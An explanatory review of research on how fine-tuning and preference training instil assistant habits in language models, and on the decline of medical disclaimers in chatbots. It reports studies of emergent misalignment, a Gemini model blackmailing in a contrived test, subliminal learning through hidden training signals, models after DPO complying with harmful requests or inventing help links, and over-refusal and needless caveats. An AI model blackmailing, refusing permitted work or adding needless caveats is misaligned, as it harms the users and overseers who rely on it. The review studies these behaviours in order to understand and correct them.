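The most elaborate method is the influence function. *Concept Influence* gives the formula as

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log probability of a both-sides answer, and ∇φ is the change in the weights that would raise φ fastest. ∇L(z) is the change that would raise the training loss on example z fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss over all the training data curves as the weights move, so H⁻¹ shrinks changes that would sharply raise that loss. A positive score means that giving z more weight in training should make the behaviour more common.

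As an invented example, suppose a model had only two weights, with ∇φ = (2, 1) and ∇L(z) = (−3, 1). If H made no difference, the score would be −(2 × −3 + 1 × 1) = 5. If the loss curved twice as sharply along the first weight, that weight's contribution would halve and the score would fall to 2. A real Hessian has a row and a column for every trained weight, so it is far too large to compute. Rosser and Lee used a standard approximation called EK-FAC, which still took about two hours on eight high-end processors.

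The second method is a probe. For each behaviour, Olmo 3 32B wrote some answers that showed it strongly and others that lacked it. Rosser and Lee recorded the internal states these answers produced and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. The regression gives a direction, ŵ, of length 1, and the score of a training example x is

s(x) = ŵ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is the average internal state over the example and μ is the average over all the training examples. An example scores highly if the model represents it much as it represents answers that show the behaviour.

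The third method compares the model before and after SFT. Let h₀ and h₁ be the average internal states of the two versions. For K questions that bring out the behaviour, the average shift is

v = (1/K) Σₖ [h₁(qₖ) − h₀(qₖ)],

and a training example's score is

s(x) = v̂ · [h₁(x) − h₀(x)],

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The score is high if SFT changed the model's representation of the example in the same direction as its representation of the questions.

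In the fourth method, Gemini 3 Flash read every example and scored it from −5 to 5 for its likely effect on the behaviour. Its instructions were to ignore the topic and look for indirect influences in the way the assistant responded. The prompt for "your feelings are valid" mostly listed signs of deference, such as accepting a flawed premise, so Gemini may have given too little weight to plain sympathy.

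These methods are more closely related than they look. *Concept Influence* starts from the influence formula and replaces φ with the strength of a concept v in the model's internal state, a. If H and some similar corrections are ignored, what remains is approximately proportional to

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where y is the training answer to request x and y′ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Dropping the second term leaves v · a(x, y), which is essentially a probe score. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds this way, 142 seconds with the second term, and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. But the second term can matter. A training answer full of disclaimers gets a high probe score even if the model would have written the same disclaimers itself, in which case it has little to learn from the example.

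### A test with a known cause

Rosser and Lee first tried the methods on a problem where they knew the right answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture also gives misaligned answers to questions unrelated to finance, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on the ordinary conversations alone doesn't cause this. They used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete.

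| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Financial examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| By their known source | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge found nearly all the bad examples, and the probe did well too. EK-FAC found more of them than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so some of the financial examples must have had a larger effect than others. *Concept Influence* describes the same unequal effects in similar datasets. In its tests, filtering by concept-based scores removed the most misalignment, but those scores took as long to compute as ordinary influence scores.

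This control is much easier than the main experiment. The bad examples came from one source and shared one theme, and fine-tuning on such narrow material leaves unusually clear traces in a model's internal state. Each method could also delete half of the data, but at most a quarter in the main experiment. The control shows that the methods can find a distinct cause, but not that they can find a faint one spread over many subjects.

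### Filtering the SFT data

For each behaviour and method, Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10 per cent of the 25,000 examples, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number at random. They repeated this with the top 25 per cent. Except for refusal, targeted deletions generally did no better than random ones, and some did worse.

Deleting 2,500 examples chosen for phrases like "your feelings are valid" left the model validating people's feelings as often as before. This is especially surprising because the deletion should have been more than enough to remove such examples. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples, or about 50, combined "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and only 1.2 per cent contained "feeling".

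A lower score doesn't always mean that the filter found the right examples, because any retrained model that answers badly will show less of an assistant's habits. The model retrained after filtering with the probe made fewer references to ethical frameworks, but it had hardly become an assistant at all, and it scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour too.

For both-sides framing, Rosser and Lee also deleted more and more of the data in the order the judge had ranked it. The habit declined, but at about the same rate as when they deleted examples at random.

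They then edited the examples, stripping out the pairs of asterisks that mark bold text in the training data, and retrained. The share of answers that used bold did not fall, but this result is in doubt. A reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right examples, and not just the coding ones, did help. The reader also found that the mid-trained model already used bold in 69 per cent of answers when it had a chat template, compared with 29 per cent at the starting point in the original experiment. The reader used different questions and warned that the replication could have subtle mistakes, but such a large difference suggests that the apparent effect of SFT depends heavily on the prompt.

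### Training on code alone

If a habit depended on particular examples, a model trained only on unrelated ones shouldn't acquire it. Rosser and Lee retrained the mid-trained model on only the coding problems, and separately on only the reasoning and science problems. Both-sides framing and the political leanings appeared anyway. The habits of using bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after the full training, and refusal didn't increase at all.

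The deletion and addition results are both what one would expect if the model learned to refuse from identifiable examples. Refusal fell when Rosser and Lee deleted the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest. A model trained on code did not refuse, but refusal returned when they added the top-ranked quarter of the examples to the coding data, and the resulting model refused more than the one trained without the top 10 per cent. They do not report adding a random quarter for comparison, so some of the recovery could come from ordinary conversations.

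*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides some further evidence that individual examples matter for refusal. In experiments on a small Llama model, removing pairs that mainly affected the wrong internal features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all the pairs. The evidence is modest because the simplified model of refusal used to choose the pairs was right 69.6 per cent of the time on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 68 per cent.

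### An existing character or a signal everywhere

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the habits they couldn't filter out. The mid-trained model may already have learned to play one or more assistant characters with these habits, and SFT made it adopt such a character more consistently. Any examples of an assistant at work could do that, including coding problems. Alternatively, SFT may have taught the habits through faint signals in nearly all the examples, so that deleting a tenth of the examples left enough to teach them.

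The first explanation is plausible for Olmo 3 because some of the assistant-style text in its mid-training came from Tülu 3, and the developers reused Tülu 3 data for SFT. This explanation is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis in which the model learns the assistant's manner from mid-training rather than from ordinary web text.

To test this, Rosser and Lee began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its training text. This made the model more like the fine-tuned version on every behaviour except refusal, and on some behaviours the two matched. They still differed on bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weaker after training on code.

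They also compared only the answers that passed another check for whether they were usable as an assistant's reply. This again brought the two models closer together, but only 14.5 per cent of the mid-trained model's answers passed, and as few as 4 per cent for one behaviour. With 100 answers per behaviour, some of these comparisons must include only a few of its replies.

In a further test, Rosser and Lee took answers from the official fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a habit appeared, and had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. This is similar to Lin and colleagues' word-by-word comparison. For most habits, the two models continued in much the same way. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so Rosser and Lee think SFT taught those two. But filtering had almost no effect on validating feelings, so a habit can come from SFT without depending on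 any small set of examples that these methods can find.

One reader objected that much of Olmo 3's mid-training text resembles its SFT data, so the experiment started from a model that was already partly an assistant. Rosser and Lee shared this concern and repeated some of the tests on the checkpoint from before mid-training. That model gave a usable answer only 0.6 per cent of the time, and adding "Okay, " didn't help. After four times as much fine-tuning, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits.

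Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, particularly for validating feelings at 10 per cent, but still less well than Rosser and Lee had expected. Training on code alone also reproduced less of the full assistant than it had before. Mid-training therefore seems to make the habits harder to remove, but a character formed at that stage can't be the only reason they persist. If it were, filtering should have worked well. Again, the models with fewer of the habits were often worse assistants, so the improvement from filtering may be smaller than it looks.

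The remaining resistance could come from signals spread through the SFT data, and such signals can be very hard to see. In an Anthropic experiment, a model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This effect, called subliminal learning, is known from models that share the same starting weights, but other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers in Olmo 3's SFT data. So ordinary patterns of style are more likely to carry the signal here. For example, a coding answer that compares two approaches before choosing one could encourage both-sides framing without mentioning anything controversial.

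Both explanations also apply to models other than chat models. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had already found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept.

The results may not carry over to the full-sized training run. Rosser and Lee's model gave usable answers only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the official version. Their adapters, trained on 1 per cent of the data, might also rely more on the model's existing behaviour than full SFT does. The results also don't apply to filtering pretraining data, as Rosser and Lee agreed when a reader raised the point.

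### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026 before Rosser and Lee's results, describes similar failures in Gemini. It covers three traits: blackmail in a contrived test, negative emotion when a user keeps calling the model wrong, and date confusion, where the model doubts that the year is really 2026. Date confusion is the most relevant here because it resembles a misplaced hedge, in that the model expresses doubt about something it has been told.

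They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 requests from Olmo's SFT data, but with answers from different models. The model acquired date confusion and a tendency to blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo's originals, so those two traits came mainly from the answers rather than the requests or the base model. Negative emotion depended much less on which model had written the answers.

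The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 requests, either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. When they used Olmo's answers for these requests and Gemini's for the rest, date confusion largely disappeared. When they instead deleted the 734 requests and kept Gemini's answers for the rest, date confusion hardly changed. The pattern was the same for blackmail and the 540 requests where an answer involved role-play.

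The difference probably arises because deletion leaves the model with no example of how to behave in those situations. It has to generalise from the remaining answers, which all come from a model with the trait. A replacement answer shows it the alternative. Google DeepMind describes the behaviour as "leaking in" to fill the gap after deletion, and does not know whether it comes from an assistant character or from milder versions of the trait elsewhere in the data.

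This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that rewriting answers works better than deleting examples. To stop a model from opening with "I'm not a doctor", it is therefore probably better to keep the medical questions in the training data and supply answers without the phrase. Nobody has run that exact experiment on Olmo 3.

But replacing answers can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to them. For 89 requests from a safety dataset, either Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer. These were less than 1 per cent of the data, but using Gemini's answers for them and Olmo's for the other 9,911 requests increased blackmail.

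### How caution changes from stage to stage

Training after SFT also affects caution. One group of researchers gave Olmo 3 7B nearly 44,000 requests after each stage of training. Each request made the model favour one of two values, drawn from a set of 265 that included trauma responsiveness and luxury. An AI judge rated how far each answer favoured each value, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the values.

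Cautious values ranked low in the base model, as expected of a model that mostly continues whatever text it receives. They rose during SFT, which includes examples written for safety, and fell back during preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least, possibly because it mainly rewards answers that a program can check.

The ranking partly measures refusal, because for some values the answers that most strongly supported them were consistently refusals. A model that refuses more will therefore appear to hold those values more strongly. This means the results can't show whether Olmo 3 also gained and lost disclaimers at the same stages.

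*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) found the same reversal with standard refusal tests. It compared two Llama and two Olmo models before and after DPO. DPO made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, but also fewer ordinary requests and fewer harmless ones that sound harmful. It seems to have made them less inclined to refuse requests of any kind.

In one of the paper's examples, the model refused an unsafe request and redirected the user after SFT, but after DPO it complied with more of the request and added disclaimers. Counting disclaimers would make the model look more cautious after DPO, when it had actually become less cautious.

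Preference data can make a model less cautious even when the preferred answers are the more cautious ones. The researchers who ranked Olmo 3's values also trained its SFT version on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and the model became less cautious. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but both were less safe than what the model would have written itself. The effect of a preference pair therefore depends on what the model already tends to write as well as on which answer was preferred.

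They also took 16,000 of Olmo 3's own preference pairs and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. Training on the swapped pairs made the model more cautious, and this effect was larger and clearer than the decrease in caution from training on the original pairs. It was apparently easier to reinforce the caution Olmo 3 had learned in SFT than to undo it.

Gemini may follow a similar pattern in the last stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of the model's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers hadn't expected this and don't claim it holds for other companies' models.

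### Predicting the change before training

If preference data can undo some of what SFT taught, developers need to know what it will change before they train on it. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to predict the effects of Dolci, the collection of about 260,000 preference pairs used for Olmo 3. They first put Llama 3.1 8B through the SFT stage of Olmo 3's training. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal state into features that are each active only for certain kinds of text.

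Each feature in each pair gets a score of 1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers group features that tend to occur together, such as those for refusals, and average their scores to get u for each pair. They also group pairs whose answers concern similar things. For each group of pairs they calculate

Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it).

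Suppose, again with invented figures, that the refusal features average −0.30 in pairs about crime fiction and −0.05 in all other pairs. Then Δ is −0.25, which suggests that the preference labels discourage refusal particularly strongly in crime fiction. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes general tendencies, such as preferred answers being longer and so having more active features of every kind.

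The researchers then trained the model with DPO and measured how much the features in its answers had changed. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicted changes in answers to particular kinds of request, had an R² of 0.58. Some of those kinds made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, so training may have had little effect on them.

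The 0.9 is impressive, but it describes changes in internal features on requests taken from Dolci. It doesn't mean the method can predict 90 per cent of a model's behaviour with new users, or how many more disclaimers the model will write. The method also predicted the loss of refusals, which the researchers then confirmed on separate tests, and this is better evidence that it is useful in practice.

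Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also found changes that nobody would have thought to test for. One group of preference pairs asked for fan fiction in which characters pass wind in a pond and the fish die. The preferred answers described the scene in vivid detail and the rejected ones were polite refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. From another group, about sensitive topics, the model learned to add links to sources of help, a little like an automatic "please see a professional", but nearly all the links were invented, so users couldn't follow them.

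The researchers could trace these changes to particular pairs because Dolci is public. They could also change one part of the training and compare the result with the official checkpoints, as the Allen Institute notes in its account of the work (Ai2, 2026).

### Finding and correcting the preference pairs

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri tested whether deleting preference pairs can restore a model's lost caution. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests it had refused after SFT. They subtracted the model's internal state for the refusal from its state for the harmful answer, and averaged the differences over 150 requests. They then looked for preference pairs where the difference between the model's states for the preferred and rejected answers pointed in the same direction.

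In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs were the reverse, so the same dataset contained examples for and against refusing. The table shows the results of changing the data and repeating DPO.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
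| Delete data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs were about 8 per cent of the total. Deleting them did not increase over-refusal on XSTest, while swapping them slightly reduced the model's maths score. As in Google DeepMind's experiments, training on opposite examples worked better than removing the original ones, though the difference was smaller here.

The probe also did better than an AI judge and a gradient-based method when the researchers deleted 30,000 pairs, although both beat it at the smallest number of deletions. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run over the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. In Rosser and Lee's financial test, however, the judge was the most accurate. A judge can easily recognise obviously bad financial advice, but the effect of a preference pair is harder to predict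 because it depends on how the two answers differ and on what the model would otherwise do.

These results fit Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal is easier to filter than other habits. They don't show that filtering works better on preference data in general. Bhalla and colleagues deleted the preference pairs that taught questionable fan fiction, but DPO on the remaining pairs still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data and suggest that the remaining pairs amplified what the model had learned there.

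Developers can also leave the data alone and change the reward. If s measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted trait, they can train on

r′ = r − λs,

where r is the original reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. Adding λs instead encourages a trait. Bhalla and colleagues used this to encourage appropriate refusals, and it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Deleting pairs can stop a model from learning a habit, but it can't strengthen one beyond what the data supports.

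The penalty works less well when the trait is closely tied to others. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, and usually reduced tables, emojis and dashes as well. Scores based on individual sparse autoencoder features caused fewer side effects but also removed less of the targeted formatting. Similarly, if a model represents "I'm not a doctor" and "people with kidney problems should avoid ibuprofen" as two instances of medical caution, penalizing the disclaimer could also remove the warning that the user needs.

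## The decline of medical disclaimers and developers' rules on caveats

Most commercial chatbots have largely stopped saying they aren't doctors when they answer medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put the same 500 medical questions to 17 language models from five developers. The oldest model, from 2022, gave a disclaimer in 26.3 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.97 per cent for the models from 2025.

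The questions came from common searches on Google and medical websites, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. The researchers sent each question to every model three times between late February and mid-April 2025, so the years refer to when the models were released. They also showed image-reading models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

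An answer counted only if the model stated outright that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so "please speak to a pharmacist" would not count.

| Release year | Average for medical questions | Rates reported for individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
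| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 0%, Grok 3 0% |

The averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The first figure comes from a single model. The 2024 figure covers nine models, but the eight besides Gemini 1.5 Flash average only about 1.3 per cent, so most of the fall had happened by then. Sharma and colleagues report a drop of 8.1 percentage points a year, but that is the slope of a line through these four averages.

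The rate also varied widely by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those about drug safety and interactions. There was therefore almost no room for a decline on questions such as those about taking ibuprofen with paracetamol.

The results for images differ more between developers.

| Model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin |
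|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta (2023) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sharma and colleagues report that the overall disclaimer rate fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The second figure can't be an average of all the 2025 models, because they average about 10 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash included. Google's rate for chest X-rays rose from one generation to the next. So "almost none" fairly describes the OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic models, but not Google's when they read medical images.

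### Disclaimers and referrals

Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) provide earlier figures, from October 2023, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*. They asked four OpenAI and Microsoft systems about health claims, many of them false, such as that vegetarians are unaffected by COVID. For each system, they read 100 answers that had agreed with a false claim. ChatGPT gave generic advice to consult a medical professional in 25 per cent of these answers, GPT-4 in 28 per cent and Bing Copilot in 32 per cent. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, rarely did.

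ChatGPT's 25 per cent is not directly comparable to Sharma and colleagues' 26.3 per cent, because Kaur and colleagues counted mainly referrals, which Sharma and colleagues left out. Kaur and colleagues separately recorded statements like "As an AI language model, I cannot provide this information", and found them at the start of about 9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, 4 per cent of GPT-4's and 2 per cent of Bing Copilot's. After such a statement, ChatGPT usually still discussed the claim.

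Kaur and colleagues attribute the general differences between InstructGPT and ChatGPT to RLHF. This is a doubtful explanation for the disclaimers, since OpenAI had used RLHF on InstructGPT too. InstructGPT's answers were also much shorter, at 50 to 70 words compared with ChatGPT's 100 to 500, which left less room for a closing reminder. Still, the comparison suggests that a model could learn to follow instructions well without learning to add disclaimers.

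Nobody appears to have repeated Sharma and colleagues' test on newer models. The nearest follow-up is *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, by Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026). In July 2025 they tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97 per cent advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse, and fewer than 1 per cent contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

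GPT-4o and Grok 3, which were in both studies, gave almost no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' text test, but 88 and 89 per cent of their answers in Reis and colleagues' study plainly told the patient to see a doctor, sometimes urgently. These models seem to have stopped saying they are unqualified but kept telling people to see a doctor. The questions may explain part of the difference, because Reis and colleagues used only patients asking for advice about undiagnosed symptoms, whereas many of the Google searches in Sharma and colleagues' test were general. Reis and colleagues also recorded only the strongest kind of advice in each answer, so an unknown number of the answers that recommended a doctor also included a disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor".

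Other recent studies found far more disclaimers. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o said that it couldn't give formal medical advice or a diagnosis in 96.9 per cent of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 76.8 per cent and Claude in 60 per cent. Sharma and colleagues used a similar definition of a disclaimer but found rates of 1 or 2 per cent for late-2024 versions of GPT-4o on X-rays and skin. The typical replies in the hip study mention "your child's medical team", so models may be more likely to add a disclaimer when a worried parent asks than when the question is "What does my chest X-ray mean?"

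The pattern can also reverse between text and images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 study of back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8 per cent of text answers but 28 per cent of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every text answer and in no answer about images. The 28 per cent figure is rough because the study used only five image questions. Still, results this far apart mean no single percentage describes how often chatbots give medical disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues' figures are most useful for comparing models that received identical questions.

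### What could have caused the fall

The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.5 could have arisen at any stage, because a new generation of models usually has a new base model, trained on different text. The speed of the change alone therefore doesn't establish that it came from post-training or a product decision.

GPT-4o provides better evidence. Its disclaimer rate for mammograms fell from 11.7 per cent in the May 2024 version to 1.7 per cent in the August version and zero in the November version. Developers seldom pretrain a model from scratch for an update that keeps the same name, so the most likely cause is something OpenAI did after pretraining. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the versions, and Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the decline to particular updates.

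Changes in users' prompts can't have caused the decline, because every model received the same prompts within a few weeks. Changes to the ChatGPT website or app can't have caused it either, because the researchers used the developers' APIs, which let programs send requests to a model directly. A developer could still have added hidden instructions on its own servers.

Greater ability is a stronger alternative explanation for the decline. Among the image-reading models, those that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). However, newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.5 were also released within months of each other, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8 per cent of chest X-rays and GPT-4.5 for none. Ability doesn't explain that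 difference, and developers' choices explain it more easily.

A general change of style could have removed disclaimers without anyone intending it. For example, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an announcement from October 2026 that GPT-6 would become more concise and less flattering for people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, while the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive plans stayed the same. The announcement doesn't mention disclaimers, but a model that learns to be brief may well drop a standard opening disclaimer. Post-training could have reduced disclaimers in this way.

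New pretraining data is hard to rule out as a cause of the decline because none of these developers publishes its data. The most obvious change in that data, the spread of chatbot answers and their disclaimers across the web, would have made disclaimers more common, though developers could have filtered such text out or added synthetic text without disclaimers.

None of this shows whether the companies meant to remove the disclaimers, since the published rates would look the same either way. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher interviewed by O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, suggests that dropping disclaimers makes people less worried about false advice and so increases use. Preference training may also have reduced disclaimers less deliberately, since visitors to Arena voted against answers that included them.

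### What developers write about caveats

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this as a developer-level rule, meaning that a company building a product on the model can override it but an ordinary user can't. A model doesn't have to add a disclaimer to follow the rule. It can explain what ibuprofen does to the kidneys without telling a particular patient what to take.

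OpenAI changed its wording on harmful requests that year. In February, it wrote that some categories of instruction "require refusal or extra caution". By October, it had replaced "extra caution" with "safe completion", the name of the method it used to train GPT-5. A model can show extra caution by just adding a warning to its answer, whereas a safe completion has to leave the dangerous part out. Both versions recommend "expressing uncertainty" as one way to limit the damage from mistakes.

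The 2026 versions contain less about style and more about general values. In August, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current version, dated 29 October, is built around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and the release notes list honesty and transparency among them. The same update removed most of the detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

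OpenAI is clearer about the caveats it doesn't want. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good answer notes the heavy regulation and provides the plan, while an answer that starts with ethical questions breaks the rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly lists needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious assistant.

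These documents can't explain most of the decline in medical disclaimers. When OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024, it had already released GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which included disclaimers less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rates were close to zero before OpenAI added "safe completion" to the Spec. OpenAI also says it usually aims to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of its current models, so a rule may record a change already under way.

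A developer's stated rule doesn't show that its models follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the company's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. OpenAI trained the older models under earlier rules, which lowers their scores somewhat. It also designed the test and supplied the grader. The test averages fewer than three conversations per point, too few to show how well a model follows any one rule on caveats.

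*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 per cent on an earlier Claude constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent but did worse on the rule about regulated advice, which is the rule that most concerns medical answers. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at avoiding judgemental refusals, so in 2025 they seem to have followed the rules against preaching better than the rule about regulated advice. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models adhere to such documents, which would make gaps like this easier to see.

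### Changing caveats with instructions

A developer can write a rule and train the model on it, but a company or user who can't retrain the model can change its behavior only through the prompt. OpenAI divides its rules accordingly. Hard rules, such as those against helping to make a bomb, apply no matter what anyone asks. Defaults, which cover most matters of tone, detail and format, apply until someone asks for something else. Anthropic's January constitution lets users tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as nothing indicates that they are at risk.

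Prompts can have very large effects on caveats. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* tested three models on questions about Kawasaki disease, an illness of young children that inflames the blood vessels. It compared answers given without a special prompt to answers given under two prompts labelled PF and DL, apparently for "parent-friendly" and "doctor-level". It counted both disclaimers and reminders to see a professional as cautionary statements.

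| Model | Cautionary statements with the DL prompt | With the PF prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | About 70% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.7% | About 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 20.0% | 77.3% |

Changing the prompt, without retraining, was enough to take GPT-4o from cautioning most readers to cautioning hardly any. If the labels mean what they appear to, the models behaved sensibly, because a paediatrician doesn't need to be told to consult a paediatrician. But anyone can claim to be a doctor, and a prompt that changes the intended reader may remove useful warnings along with the stock phrases. The study didn't test a plain request to leave out disclaimers.

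A developer's system prompt can have just as strong an effect, as Llama 2's did when it made the model refuse harmless questions. But a prompt works only while it is present, and the next company to use the model may write a different one. Changing the training answers or the reward alters what the model does without instructions. Kim and Kim's experiments with rewritten safety answers measured that kind of change directly, whereas the compliance scores for the Model Spec cover too many rules at once to isolate the effect of any one. For a company that wants fewer disclaimers in one product, trying a new prompt first is cheaper than retraining, and the Kawasaki results suggest that it may be enough.

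### Are fewer disclaimers an improvement?

Sharma and colleagues think the decline is dangerous. They argue that even an accurate model makes mistakes, and that a fluent answer without a disclaimer can seem to come from a clinician. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Some older models already varied their disclaimers with severity to a degree. GPT-4 Turbo gave disclaimers for 34 per cent of mammograms overall but for 52 per cent of those in the category most suggestive of cancer, and across the models disclaimers were significantly more common for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. Disclaimers therefore gave patients a faint signal of severity, which they lost when later models dropped them.

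The argument for dropping disclaimers is that a routine one, like a routine "probably", gives the reader no information. GPT-3.5 Turbo put disclaimers on four fifths of its answers about mental health and almost none of its answers about drug interactions, so they were a poor guide to danger. Kaur and colleagues found no generic disclaimer in three quarters of the wrong ChatGPT answers they examined. They didn't report the rate for correct answers, so it is unclear whether answers with a disclaimer were any more likely to be wrong.

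Referrals to doctors seem to have survived, but they have drawbacks. In Reis and colleagues' study, most of GPT-4o's answers to patients with minor complaints told them to see a doctor, although the raters thought online advice was enough to begin with. All four models gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases, but the researchers warn that such caution could still send people to doctors unnecessarily.

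Disclaimers protect people only if people act on them, and the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers alone had little effect on how people perceived AI-generated content, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. They suggest that a vague disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" may work less well than one about the patient's own situation.

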